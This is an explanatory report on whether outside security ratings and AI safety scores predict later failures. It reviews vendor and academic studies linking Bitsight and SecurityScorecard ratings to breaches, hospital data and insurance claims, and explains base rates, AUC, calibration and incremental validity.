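# Whether third-party AI safety scores can predict real-world failures

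## What security ratings and AI safety scores are, and how a prediction is tested

Third-party AI safety scores are grades that outside organisations give to companies developing artificial intelligence, and test results that outside organisations publish for individual AI models. People who buy, regulate or insure AI systems want to know whether a poor score means a higher chance of harm later, but the scores are too new to have much of a track record. The nearest precedent is in cybersecurity, where commercial firms have graded other companies' defences from the outside since 2011. Researchers and insurers have compared those grades with later breaches, incidents where someone gains access to data or systems without permission.

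### How Bitsight makes a rating

An outside-in security rating is a score for an organisation's security that a rating firm computes from what it can observe over the internet, without the organisation's cooperation. Bitsight (2026), a rating company based in Boston, describes its method in a white paper with enough detail to follow the process from raw data to published rating, but keeps the exact formula secret.

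Bitsight starts with data from more than 100 sources. Some of it comes from sensors around the internet that detect malicious traffic, attempts to guess passwords, and the signals that infected machines send to the criminals who control them. Bitsight collects the rest by contacting servers, without trying to break into them. It records which ports are open (a port is a numbered entrance for one kind of network traffic), which software versions the servers run, and whether those versions have known security flaws.

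Each observation belongs to an internet address or a domain name, but the rating belongs to a company, so Bitsight keeps a map of which addresses each company owns. It draws the map from public registries and its own techniques, and revises it as companies buy, sell and move equipment. This step, called attribution, is prone to error. *The Evolution of CyberSecurity Risk Ratings*, a slide deck from the rival firm SecurityScorecard, describes attribution as probabilistic estimates with some error. *Security Ratings* (2019), the American Bankers Association's guide for banks that use the product, calls complete accuracy nearly impossible because some addresses on a company's map belong to someone else and some of its own are missing. The guide adds that a bank's unused addresses may lower its rating as others do, even when they are cut off from anything critical. Small firms may have hardly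 any map at all, and *Scoring the Unscorables* (Sarabi, Karir and Liu, 2025) tries to address this gap by examining companies' websites instead. Bitsight says that corrections to its maps usually leave the rating unchanged, and otherwise raise it as often as they lower it. Even if errors balance out on average, a single wrong address could still distort the rating of a firm that has only five.

Bitsight then sorts the observations into "risk vectors", 26 of them in January 2026, each covering one area of security. Most fall under "diligence", which includes whether the company fixes known software holes promptly, whether it leaves needless ports open, whether its certificates (the files that let a browser verify and encrypt a connection) are sound, and whether outsiders can forge its email. Another group, "compromised systems", covers signs of infection, such as machines that send spam or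 belong to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The small remainder covers employees' use of file-sharing networks. Infections count against a company for months, though less as time passes, because Bitsight's data indicate that they reveal weaknesses that take time to repair. A badly configured server stops counting once Bitsight can confirm the repair, or after 60 days if it can't.

Bitsight adjusts the raw counts for company size, because large companies have more machines that can go wrong and would otherwise score worse. It then ranks every organisation on each risk vector and converts the rank into a letter grade. According to Bitsight's help page, an A means the top 10% of companies and an F the bottom 20%.

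Finally, Bitsight combines the vectors in a weighted sum. Since July 2026, diligence has made up 71.5% of the rating, compromised systems 26% and user behaviour 2.5%. One vector, Critical Vulnerability Management, accounts for a fifth of the total. *Bitsight's Ratings Algorithm Update for 2026 Makes Risk Vectors More Impactful* (Al Rashid, Hadjinicolaou and Yang, 2026) explains that this vector replaced an older measure of patching speed and gives more credit for fixing the most severe vulnerabilities quickly. Bitsight stretches the weighted sum onto a scale from 250 to 900, of which it currently uses 300 to 820, and rounds down to the nearest ten to avoid suggesting more precision than the rating has. It places most companies towards the upper end, reasoning that breaches are fairly uncommon. If a company has had a serious security incident, Bitsight also deducts points, and the deduction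 shrinks with time.

All of this covers only what is visible from outside the company's network. Bitsight acknowledges that it generally cannot see how a network is laid out inside, or what other controls make up for a weakness visible from outside. Staff training and the way employees log in are also invisible from outside, according to the bankers' guide.

### Who buys ratings

The main customers for security ratings are companies worried about their suppliers. A large bank may depend on thousands of outside firms, each of which could leak its data or take its systems down, and it cannot send auditors to them all. A rating is cheap, updates daily and doesn't require the supplier's permission. Forrester's *Cyber Risk Ratings Fade Out; Actionable Intelligence Takes The Spotlight* (2026), a market analysis, found that many customers already use ratings this way and far fewer use them to monitor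 their own networks. Forrester expects the score to matter less over time, as buyers ask for help deciding what to fix. Some of the demand comes from regulation. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to monitor the technology risk their suppliers pose (Hanad, Acheli and colleagues, *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings*, 2026).

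Insurers consult ratings when deciding whom to cover and what to charge, and Bitsight says its users also include boards, regulators and companies planning an acquisition. These users need different things from the same rating. A supplier manager needs to know which suppliers to contact first, while an insurer setting a premium needs something closer to the probability of a claim.

Buyers asked early for evidence that the ratings work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Principles for Fair and Accurate Security Ratings* (2017) calls for rating companies to validate their methods and show how their models have performed in the past. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Microsoft and the main rating firms supported the principles. The principles do not specify what a validation must include.

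### Scores for AI companies and AI models

AI safety scores come in two kinds. An AI safety scorecard grades companies on their practices, disclosures and test results; one example is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. A safety benchmark tests a model on a fixed set of prompts or tasks, and the result is usually the share on which the model behaved unsafely, for instance by explaining how to make a weapon. A leaderboard ranks models by such results. The scorecard is more like a security rating because both grade an organisation, though graders of AI companies rely much more on what those companies choose to disclose.

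### Describing, ranking and giving odds

Suppose a supplier has a security rating of 500. A buyer might read this as a description of the company's current security, such as that it patches slowly and leaves ports open. An auditor with access to the company could check that right away. The buyer might instead read the rating as a ranking, meaning that the company is more likely to suffer a breach than one rated 750. Testing that requires waiting and counting breaches. Or the buyer might want a probability, such as a 4% chance of a breach within a year. Testing a probability also requires counting breaches, but the test is stricter because about four in every hundred companies with that forecast must have a breach within the year.

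A rating can describe an organisation's security accurately and still be useless for predicting a breach if attackers get in another way, such as by tricking an employee over the phone. The description may also be inaccurate. In a comparison cited by Hanad and colleagues, Keskin and colleagues found that several rating platforms disagreed substantially about the same organisations.

Bitsight presents its rating as a measure of performance, meaning how effectively an organisation prevents incidents, and distinguishes this from the organisation's level of risk at a given moment. In support, it reports a ranking result, that companies with low ratings suffer more breaches. It does not give the probability of a breach for each rating, and its method would make that hard because the letter grades and the final scale depend on each company's position relative to all the others. If new malware doubled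 every company's chance of a breach overnight, a company rated 700 would still be rated 700. Bitsight considers this an advantage because the companies' own conduct would not have changed, but the price of insuring them would change.

AI benchmark results can be mistaken for the odds of failure in real use because they are often given as percentages. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% use a pass–fail proportion as their main or only measure, and that some present this proportion as the probability of unsafe behaviour. But a model that fails on 5% of a benchmark's prompts won't necessarily fail on 5% of real requests, because people chose which prompts to include. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate by how common such requests are in real use. If they make up one in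 1,000 requests, the estimate falls to five unsafe answers per 100,000 requests. This estimate assumes that the test prompts resemble what users type, and an unsafe answer does not always lead to harm such as an injury or a theft.

*SoK*, a 2020 survey of research on cyber insurance by Dambra, Bilge and Balzarotti, distinguishes risk assessment, which describes a company's security, from risk prediction, which forecasts incidents. An assessor lists what could cause an incident. For example, one entry in a company's risk register might describe an employee leaving a password in the source code, a stranger finding it, and a million customers facing identity theft. The assessor marks the impact as "catastrophic" and the likelihood as "possible", then lowers the likelihood to "remote" if the company has suitable controls. Dambra and colleagues object that such lists go out of date because people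 discover new vulnerabilities daily, that the root causes of major incidents seldom become public, and that experts estimate the likelihoods without feedback from actual events.

A prediction can rely on measurable signs that have accompanied problems before, even if those signs do not cause the problems. Car insurers, for example, use a driver's age although age does not cause crashes. Similarly, companies with expired certificates and misconfigured name servers show botnet activity more often than others. An expired certificate is plausibly a sign of wider neglect, since it does not itself infect computers.

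Signs of this sort have to be tested against data, because intuition is a poor guide to them. Dambra and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Levesque and colleagues in which visits to illegal and questionable websites were less related to malware infection than visits to sport or computer sites. Better security also may not mean proportionately fewer incidents. Attackers choose their targets, and a large, well-known company may have excellent defences and still face more attempts, by more skilful people. Dambra and colleagues ask whether doubling security would cut risk by half or by three quarters, or whether the benefit levels off, and they report that nobody knows. A sign that merely accompanies risk also makes a poor target, because a company can renew its certificates in an afternoon without fixing the underlying neglect.

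### What a test of prediction measures

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts later outcomes. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, applies this idea to whether an agent's evaluation score predicts its performance in deployment.

To test prediction, scores must be compared with later failures. Bitsight lowers a company's rating after a breach, so comparing today's ratings with last year's breaches would show a relationship even if the rating had no power to forecast. A fair test records the scores first and then waits, or uses archived scores from before each breach. The choice of outcome also matters. *Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) analysed Bitsight measurements of nearly 37,000 organisations and related them to botnet infections, which outsiders can observe in large numbers. Most buyers care mainly about breaches, which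 are rarer and which companies have reasons to keep quiet.

The base rate is the share of all rated parties that suffer the outcome in a given period. Relative risk is the probability of the outcome in one group divided by the probability in another. Bitsight's *Cyber Security Information* reports that firms rated 400 or lower were five times as likely to have a publicly disclosed breach as firms rated 700 or higher. This ratio doesn't show how likely a breach was in either group, since the relative risk is five whether the probabilities are 5% and 1% or 0.05% and 0.01%. The comparison also leaves out firms rated between 400 and 700.

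AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a score ranks cases across its whole scale. It is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen failed case as riskier than a randomly chosen unfailed one. Random guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Only the order counts, so doubling every forecast doesn't change the AUC. The rank-biserial correlation is twice the AUC minus one, so an AUC of 70% corresponds to a correlation of 0.4. Al Rashid and colleagues used this correlation to compare Bitsight's 2026 formula with the previous one, and found no clear difference in how well the two tracked breaches.

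Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. If forecasts are well calibrated, about 10 in 100 firms given a 10% risk of a breach will have one. A score can rank well and still be badly calibrated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two formulas for the ten-year risk of heart disease, tested on two million British patients. Their AUCs were almost identical, at 77.1% and 77.6%, but the formula with the higher AUC overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated formula.

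Checking calibration takes many cases. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without for a precise calibration curve. If 1% of firms have a breach each year, a rater would have to follow 20,000 firms for one year, or 4,000 firms for five, to see about 200 breaches. Raters of websites or suppliers can find that many to follow, but there are too few developers of leading AI models for anyone grading them to do the same.

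Incremental validity is how much a score improves a forecast already made from simple facts. For companies, these facts are firmographic data such as revenue, headcount, sector and country. The usual test is to build a forecast from those facts alone, add the score, and measure how much the AUC rises. Medical researchers insist on this test. *Blood-based biomarkers and major adverse cardiac events after percutaneous coronary intervention*, a review of blood tests for heart patients, explains that a marker can be strongly and repeatedly associated with an outcome and still add nothing to a model that already includes age, sex and diabetes. Similarly, a security rating that mostly reflected company size could show a high relative risk but be of no use to an insurer who already knows the headcount.

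### Flagging 10,000 firms

Suppose a test catches 90% of the firms that will have a breach in the coming year and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Dambra and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues achieved rates close to these in 2015. If the test is applied to 10,000 firms with a base rate of 1%, 100 firms will have a breach and 9,900 will not. The test correctly flags 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900, so only about 8% of the 1,080 flagged firms go on to have a breach.

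Nothing is wrong with the test. The sound firms outnumber the unlucky ones by 99 to 1, and a tenth of a very large group is bigger than nearly all of a very small one. If the test keeps its two rates, the share of flagged firms that have a breach depends on the base rate alone:

| Yearly base rate | Firms with a breach | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged firms with a breach |
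|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 50% |

A rate of about 1% is realistic. Coalition, a cyber insurer with more than 100,000 policyholders, had a claims rate of 1.54% in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). At 1.54%, about 12% of flagged firms would make a claim.

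The same test ranks firms very well. The flagged firms are 11% of the total but account for 90% of the coming breaches. Only 10 of the 8,920 unflagged firms (0.11%) will have a breach, so the relative risk for flagged firms is about 74. The AUC is 90%. A bank that can review 1,080 of its 10,000 suppliers would cover 90 of the 100 that will have a breach by reviewing the flagged ones, and about 11 by choosing at random.

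Whether 8% is good enough therefore depends on what happens to a firm after it is flagged. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* gives similar figures for a dementia screening test that catches 80% of cases, wrongly flags 5% of healthy people and looks for a condition affecting 1% of the population. Among 10,000 people, the test would produce 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones, and the paper concludes that it is almost useless. A false alarm from that test means telling a healthy person that they may be developing dementia, whereas a false alarm about a supplier may mean a questionnaire and a telephone call. The American Bankers Association similarly recommends using ratings for initial vetting, to decide which suppliers to examine more closely, and to trigger a new review when a score drops sharply, but it advises banks never to accept or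 refuse a supplier on the rating alone.

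## Security ratings compared with records of breaches

Since at least 2015, rating companies and academics have compared organisations' incident records with security scores based on externally visible evidence, and have repeatedly found more incidents among organisations with worse scores. The size of the difference is much less certain, because some of the best-known figures come from the rating companies themselves and several academic studies counted incidents quite unlike the breaches that worry supplier managers.

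### The vendors' figures

Bitsight claims, based on its own 2015 study, that companies rated 400 or lower are five times as likely to have a breach as those rated 700 or higher. The study compared two years of ratings for 27,458 companies in 22 industries with 2,671 publicly disclosed breaches from a registry kept by the insurance consultancy Advisen. Fagan announced the result for Bitsight in *From the Server Room to the Board Room* and called the company's platform the only one that indicated the risk of a disclosed breach.

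Bitsight gave no separate breach rates for the two groups, but the totals allow a rough guess. There was about one breach for every ten companies over the two years, or 5% a year if no company had more than one. If the best-rated companies had a yearly rate of 3% and the worst-rated 15%, 85 of every 100 worst-rated companies would have no disclosed breach in a given year.

The ratio also compares two widely separated ratings, 400 and 700. Choi and Johnson (2021), in *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches*, collected Bitsight ratings for hospitals and for 971 large US companies, and found that most were between 600 and 780. A buyer choosing between suppliers rated 620 and 680 can't learn much from the ratio.

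SecurityScorecard, which grades companies from A to F, wanted to improve its score by changing how much each of its ten factors counts. It used logistic regression on data from 99,076 organisations and 2,228 breaches from 2017 to 2019 to find the weights that best separated breached organisations from the rest. It limited how far the weights could move so that customers' scores would not swing too much. The new weights raised the correlation between grades and breach likelihood by 37%, and the multiple of breach likelihood for organisations graded F was about 7.7, give or take 0.9.

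A score tuned to one set of breaches will usually fit those breaches better than later ones. The problem is probably modest here, because ten weights leave little room to overfit more than 2,000 events, and SecurityScorecard repeated the analysis on 100 samples balanced by organisation size. The samples can show that the weights don't depend on a handful of firms, but because they all came from the same three years, they can't show that the weights would have worked in 2020, when attackers had moved on to other software flaws.

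The data sets behind SecurityScorecard's 7.7 and Bitsight's five are too different to show which company's ratings predict better. SecurityScorecard's breaches amount to about 0.75% of its organisations a year, less than a sixth of the rate in Bitsight's data. One likely reason is that Bitsight covered more prominent companies. Edwards and colleagues, who worked with Bitsight's data from 2015, say Bitsight chose organisations for their economic importance or because industry partners had referred them. The two companies may also have had different rules about which breaches to include.

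### Whether the score came before the breach

Bitsight deducts points for past breaches, so testing its ratings against breach records is circular unless the ratings date from before the breaches. Choi and Johnson explain that past breaches were one of the rating's four parts in the years these studies cover. Bitsight's account of its 2015 study doesn't show that the ratings came first, because it describes highly rated companies as "less likely to have experienced" a breach, which could refer to breaches before or after the rating.

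A breach can lower a company's score even when the score excludes past breaches, because intruders may use the company's machines to send spam or may leave malware behind. SecurityScorecard estimated when each breach began by allowing 90 days for its discovery. It then averaged each organisation's factor scores around that date, so the average includes scores from both before and after the break-in. If a company took longer than 90 days to notice the breach, even the earlier scores may describe a network that intruders already controlled.

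Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), took much more care over this. They gathered 258 measurements of each organisation's network:

- Five measured poor management, such as the share of its security certificates that browsers would not trust.
- Another 180 were daily counts, over 60 days, of how many of its internet addresses appeared on public blacklists for spam, phishing and scanning other networks.
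- A further 72 summarised those counts, for example by how long a bad spell usually lasted.
- The last was the number of addresses the organisation had.

The management measurements date from the first half of 2013 and the incidents from August 2013 onwards. For each victim, the blacklist counts come from the two months before the month of the incident. Liu and colleagues trained their model on the earlier half of the incidents and tested it on the later half. In this test, the model caught 90% of victims and wrongly flagged 10% of other organisations. The results held up when the researchers forecast up to a year ahead instead of one month.

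When Liu and colleagues tested each group of measurements alone, the summaries of blacklist activity were the best predictors and the management measurements were the worst, although the latter helped when combined with the others. The researchers think the summaries capture how quickly an organisation notices and cleans up a problem, which changes more slowly than attackers' methods do.

Choi and Johnson took similar precautions with the Bitsight rating itself. They followed 588 US hospitals from 2014 to 2019, a total of 3,528 hospital-years, and 257 of the hospitals had a breach. They used each rating with a one-month delay. From the month of a breach until 12 months afterwards, they used the hospital's rating from the month before the breach, so that a drop caused by the breach could not count as a prediction of it.

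The model also compares each hospital with itself, which removes the influence of anything that stays the same over the period, such as ownership or (roughly) size. It uses only data from hospitals that had a breach in some years and none in others, and in effect tests whether the breaches fell in the years when a hospital's rating was lower. Each extra point of rating went with 0.6% lower odds of a breach, which compounds to about 45% lower odds for 100 points.

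Over the 300 points from 400 to 700, the same estimate gives about a sixfold difference in odds, close to Bitsight's ratio of five. But the estimate is imprecise, which makes the agreement less impressive. The p-value of 0.015 that Choi and Johnson report implies that the data are compatible with a difference in odds of anywhere from about 1.4 times to about 25 times.

The researchers ran the same analysis on Bitsight's score for compromised systems, which covers botnets, spam and malware and has no deduction for past breaches. The relationship was weaker, at 0.4% per point, but it remained, so circularity can't easily explain the whole result. This is the best published evidence that a commercial rating carries some information about later breaches, though it comes from 257 hospitals in one country.

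Sarabi and colleagues score organisations by the technologies on their websites. They avoid the word "forecast" because they examined the websites after the incidents, when a victim might already have rebuilt its site. When they repeated the exercise with archived pages from before each incident, accuracy fell, most of all for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. But the archive keeps only part of each page, so it yielded 590 measurements of technology, compared with 1,013 from the live sites. Accuracy fell by nearly as much when the researchers restricted the live data to the smaller set, which suggests that missing data, rather than timing, caused most of the drop.

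### What counted as a failure

Liu and colleagues used more than 1,000 incidents from three public collections. In the largest collection, 368 of roughly 700 incidents were attacks on web applications. The other two included 113 website defacements and 104 attempts to knock a site offline by flooding it with traffic. The researchers left out physical theft and deliberate misuse by insiders.

The test largely measured whether signs visible from outside an organization predict attacks on systems that are also visible from outside. Untrusted certificates were the most informative of the management measurements, and Liu and colleagues suggest this is because most of their incidents involved websites. A bank worried that a supplier's employee will give away a password over the phone should expect a hit rate below 90%.

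In some incidents, the model scored a different organisation from the one that was attacked. Hackers defaced the official website of Mansfield, Ohio, which ran on servers owned by Linode, a hosting company with many other customers. Liu and colleagues could not separate the city's addresses from the rest, so they treated Linode's whole network as the victim. They kept such cases because dropping them would have left too few incidents to study.

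They also describe how the model would have handled the five biggest data breaches of 2014. With the alarm set at a score of 0.85, they count four of the five as correct, which overstates the model's success. Sony Pictures scored 0.90 and eBay 0.88, but Home Depot scored exactly 0.85 and Target, the one miss, scored 0.84. The score shown for JPMorgan Chase is that of Online Tech, a hosting company the bank used. About 10% of organisations without a reported incident would have set off the same alarm.

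Edwards and colleagues studied botnet infections rather than breaches, watching for machines that contacted the controllers of 120 botnets during 2015. A third of their 36,982 organisations had at least one infection. The number of files that an organisation's machines shared over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, correlated at 0.73 with its rate of infection. Faulty certificates, badly configured encryption and risky open services correlated at only 0.14 to 0.18. All the measurements together explained 46% of the variation in infection rates. Edwards and colleagues averaged both the measurements and the infections over the same year, so their results describe organisations during that year and do not forecast later infections.

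Bitsight told its customers that research by Edwards and colleagues correlated security ratings with breaches (Campanelli, *Research Paper Validates Security Ratings' Correlation to Likelihood of Breach*). Edwards and colleagues tested only some of the measurements that go into the rating, not the rating itself. They also briefly examined a small set of data breaches and found that breached organisations were more likely to have file sharing or botnet activity, but they called for more study before drawing firm conclusions. That check recorded only whether an organisation had any such activity. A company with 50,000 computers is more likely than one with 50 to have at least one infected machine and to have a breach, whether or not it is careless.

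The botnet results don't give much support to Bitsight's current formula either. File sharing had by far the strongest correlation with botnet infections in 2015 but now counts for very little in the rating, while certificates and open ports belong to the category with the most weight. Bitsight may have good reasons for this, since botnet infections are not breaches and employees may share files less than they did in 2015. The rating also counts infections, so the correlation with file sharing is partly between two things Bitsight already includes.

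Even among genuine break-ins, a model trained on one kind can be worse at predicting another. Sarabi and colleagues trained one model on 817 victims of hacking, malware and social engineering (tricking people into giving access) from a general database of incidents, and another on 931 victims of ransomware. Each did well on its own kind of victim, with an AUC of 92.3% for general incidents and 86.7% for ransomware. The general model's AUC for ransomware victims was only 79.3%.

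On ransomware attacks from January to July 2024, which neither model had seen, the ransomware model kept its accuracy and the general model scored 78.6%, so the passage of time doesn't explain the gap. Schools and universities dominated the general database, whereas ransomware victims were spread more evenly across health care, education and public administration. Advertising and online shopping technologies mattered more in predicting general incidents, and the software libraries a site was built with mattered more in predicting ransomware. A good result on breaches in general may therefore not carry over to ransomware, so a buyer worried about ransomware has reason to ask a rating company which incidents it used for validation.

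All these records also leave out breaches that nobody discovered or disclosed, and the effect on a validation is hard to predict. A careless company may fail to notice an intruder and so keep a clean record, which would make a good rating system look worse than it is. But newspapers and regulators scrutinize companies that hold a lot of personal data more closely, and if those companies also have untidy networks because they are large, the system would look better than it is.

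Liu and colleagues tested the effect of unreported incidents by relabelling some victims at random as organisations without incidents, and found no difference in performance. This offers limited reassurance because they drew about 1,000 comparison organisations from nearly three million, so the relabelled victims had almost no chance of selection. Incidents are also unlikely to go unreported at random, since a company can hide a stolen file more easily than a defaced home page.

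Choi and Johnson's records are the most complete, because US law requires health-care providers to report breaches that affect more than 500 people, though smaller breaches are missing. However, many reported hospital breaches came from lost or stolen equipment or from staff who looked at records without permission. A scan of the hospital's servers could probably help predict those only if it showed that the hospital was careless in general.

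### Who the victims were compared with

The choice of comparison organisations affects the results as much as the choice of victims. Liu and colleagues picked theirs at random from a register of holders of internet address blocks. Most of these holders are obscure, while the victims had attracted enough attention for someone to write up the attack. Sarabi and colleagues concede that a model trained this way may learn mainly to tell large corporations from small ones. In their own study, they tried to reduce the problem by dropping websites without a privacy policy, reasoning that a site with one probably belongs to a real organisation.

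Another team compared the same 200 victims with three groups, one drawn from a list of innovative cybersecurity companies and the other two from random samples of internet addresses and certificates. The team's models separated the victims' machines from the random groups fairly well and from the cybersecurity companies less well, because network size helped only with the random groups. In part of the analysis, a large network made an organisation look more like a victim when the comparison group was the cybersecurity companies, and less like one when it was either random group.

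Sarabi and colleagues went some way towards testing incremental validity, by checking how well an organisation's sector predicts incidents without any information about its website:

| Information in the model | AUC, general incidents | AUC, ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| Sector only | 90.7% | 80.6% |
| Website technologies only | 92.3% | 86.7% |
| Both | 94.9% | 89.5% |

A model given only an organisation's sector, such as education, finance or manufacturing, predicts general incidents nearly as well as one given more than 1,000 facts about the organisation's website. This is partly because many of the victims in the study were schools and universities, while the comparison group came from a list of popular websites, where information companies were common. Sector would probably be a weaker predictor in a random sample of organisations.

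The website model may be relying on the same coincidence. One of its most influential features was Omni CMS, a website management system popular with American universities, so the model may have learned to recognise universities. The ransomware results are more persuasive, because adding the technologies improves on sector alone by nearly nine percentage points. Sarabi and colleagues have not yet included the number of employees, but plan to.

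The meaning of a percentage also depends on the comparison group. Burton's *Independent Study Finds Hospitals With Low Bitsight Ratings Have Greater Breach Risk*, written for Bitsight, quotes Choi and Johnson's finding that hospitals rated 400 or lower had a 38.3% to 49.4% chance of a breach in a given year. McKeon's *Hospital Cybersecurity Ratings Catch Up to Other Industries* repeats the range in the trade press. But the abstract of Choi and Johnson's paper gives 14% to 33% for hospitals with low ratings.

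The body of the paper supports the higher range for the lowest ratings. The estimated chance of a breach is 49.4% at a rating of 300, 43.9% at 350 and 38.3% at 400, and it is below 32.9% from 450 upwards. The top of the abstract's range matches the figure for 450, so the abstract may be calling middling ratings low, or its numbers may come from an earlier draft. Choi and Johnson do not explain the difference.

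The estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval at a rating of 400 runs from 2.5% to 74.1%, and the intervals at ratings of 450 and above include zero.

More importantly, both ranges greatly overstate hospitals' risk of a breach because of how Choi and Johnson chose their sample. They began with about 4,800 hospitals and found 257 breaches over roughly six years, or about 1% a year. They then kept the breached hospitals and only 331 of the others, matched for size, ownership and finances, so 44% of the hospitals in their sample had a breach at some point. Such a sample is still a reasonable way to study how the odds of a breach change with the rating.

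The average hospital in the sample had a rating of about 630. If its yearly risk of a breach is 1%, and risk rises by 0.6% for each point lost, the corrected risk is roughly 4% for a hospital rated 400 and 7% for one rated 300. A fourfold or sevenfold increase is worth knowing about, but a hospital board that reads "38%" instead of "4%" will expect a breach within three years.

The forecasts from Sarabi and colleagues' model need the same correction. They closely matched the actual share of victims, but about three in ten organisations in that data set were victims, so a 30% forecast means roughly average risk.

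Hospital data also show why a given rating can't represent a fixed probability of a breach. Hospitals' average Bitsight rating rose from 592 in 2014 to 637 in 2019, but the number of health-data breaches reported to the US government also rose, from 270 in 2015 to 510 in 2019. Hospitals may well have become more secure while attackers became more interested in them. Anyone who had estimated the chance of a breach at a rating of 600 in 2014 would have needed a new estimate by 2019.

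### Who did the research

Nearly everyone who has published on this question has had a connection to a company that sells scores. Two of the researchers behind the 2015 forecasting study worked at QuadMetrics, a cyber-risk scoring company. One of them, Manish Karir, is now at SignetRisk Analytics and also worked on the study of website technologies. Jay Jacobs was at Bitsight when he worked on the botnet study. Johnson advised Bitsight in its early days and holds options in the company, which he disclosed. Bitsight supplied the hospital ratings but did not pay for the research, and Choi had no connection to the firm. The word "independent" in Burton's headline overstates the separation between the research and the companies that sell scores.

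These connections are partly unavoidable, because the rating companies own the historical scores. They don't make the results wrong, and the academic papers describe their weaknesses. Unpublished studies are a bigger concern. A rating company that found no relationship between its scores and breaches would have little reason to publish, so the published multiples are probably higher than those across all studies.

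### Critics, vendors and the purpose of a score

Critics say that ratings based on an outside view miss too much. Mike Lloyd, chief technology officer of the security company RedSeal, compared an outside score to judging a building's fire risk from "a photograph from across the street" (Krebs on Security, 2018). He accepted that a photograph reveals some important things, but thought it no substitute for an inspection.

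The usual reply is that visible neglect suggests further neglect inside the company. Krebs on Security argued in the same article that a big company that leaves obvious faults in public view for a long time probably isn't looking very hard at its internal network either. Edwards and colleagues likewise attribute their correlations to immature security.

The critics are right if they mean that a rating can't tell a buyer whether a particular supplier will have a breach. Even on Bitsight's own figures, most of the worst-rated companies probably had no disclosed breach in a given year, because of the base rates already described. If the critics mean that ratings have no relationship to later breaches, the hospital study is evidence against that claim, and so is the forecasting study if its measurements are a fair stand-in for a rating.

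Phil Venables, a former head of information security at Goldman Sachs who helped write the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's principles, published a critique of security ratings at about the time of the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malicious code in the company's software updates. Roxe replied for Bitsight, a ratings vendor, in *A response to Security Ratings* and agreed with almost all of the critique. The attack was a good example of what a rating can miss, since customers with perfect certificates and no needless open ports also installed the update.

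Bitsight's *Understand cyber risk in healthcare with cybersecurity ratings and benchmarks*, a sales page online in 2026, calls the company's ratings the only ones "proven to correlate with risk of data breach". "Only" is hard to defend because SecurityScorecard has also published a correlation. "Correlate" is fair, but it is a weaker claim than a hurried reader might think.

By 2026, much of the industry was playing down the overall score. Forrester (2024) had complained that customers lacked trust in ratings and that vendors explained their scoring methods poorly. Forrester (2026) reported that security professionals see the overall rating as "a low-value commodity" and value the underlying data more, which can identify a specific fault for a supplier to fix. In November, its analyst Paul McKay summed up what security chiefs want in the headline "Risk Reduction, Not Another Cyber Risk Rating".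 Bitsight (2026) itself described the market as moving from static ratings to "dynamic, data-driven intelligence" when it announced that Forrester had named it a leader.

If security ratings are mainly a way to find faults, how well they have predicted breaches matters less. A supplier manager who learns that a server has a known vulnerability can ask for a repair without any forecast, because the supplier can check whether the fault is there. The ratings' predictive record still matters for deciding which faults to fix first, and for anyone who sets a price or refuses a contract based on a rating.

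Black Kite, a rival of SecurityScorecard, wants to replace letter grades with estimates of ransomware likelihood and financial impact. Its *A Letter Grade Can't Tell You What a Breach Will Cost* declares the era of letter grades over, and another of its pages argues that a score alone lacks the context a company needs to discuss risk internally. That complaint is sensible, because "we could lose two million dollars" is easier to act on than a C. But an expected loss is a probability multiplied by a cost, so it is right only if both are. Testing it requires records of which companies had breaches and what those breaches cost, and public breach registries seldom include the cost.

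## Security ratings compared with insurance claims

Insurance claims record many breaches that never appear in the news or a public registry. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) cites a survey in which 71% of cybersecurity leaders said they might not report a data breach, mainly because they feared their bosses' reaction or bad publicity. A company with cyber insurance still has a reason to tell its insurer, because the insurer will probably pay. The paper also cites an analysis by the broker Willis, which found that 92% of the losses policyholders reported were covered.

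Insurers also know which customers had no claim, so researchers can use those customers as the comparison group. With a breach registry, they have to find comparison companies elsewhere. Each policy has a start date, so researchers can look up the rating that an underwriter (the person who decides whom to insure and on what terms) could have seen that day.

An insurance claim usually means somebody lost money. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, a review of 18 studies of security measures, Woods and Seymour (2024) point out that academics often count infected devices instead, which a security team may clean up before they do any harm.

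### What claims leave out

Companies with cyber insurance are not typical. Howden Re, a reinsurance broker, found that they fix software flaws faster than companies without it. Insurers also turn away some applicants with weak security, so the worst-defended companies may never enter the data. Their absence probably makes ratings look less predictive than they would across all companies.

Some claims have little to do with the policyholder's own defences, so a scan of its servers can't do much to predict them. Financial fraud made up 30% of claims at the cyber insurer At-Bay, according to its *2026 InsurSec Report* (2026). Another 14% involved losses that began at the policyholder's suppliers or customers, with no security failure at the policyholder. Privacy lawsuits were also rising quickly.

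Claims records are also untidy. In *External Scanning for Insurance*, Georgiou, Pocock and Poynter (2022) had to use keywords and judgement to sort descriptions such as "money gone" and "trouble accessing their systems" into types of attack. Brokers also count different things. US regulators recorded nearly 50,000 claims on 4.37 million policies in 2024, or about 1.1%, according to NAIC's *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* (2025). Georgiou and colleagues put the share of firms with a loss in their data at around 5% a year.

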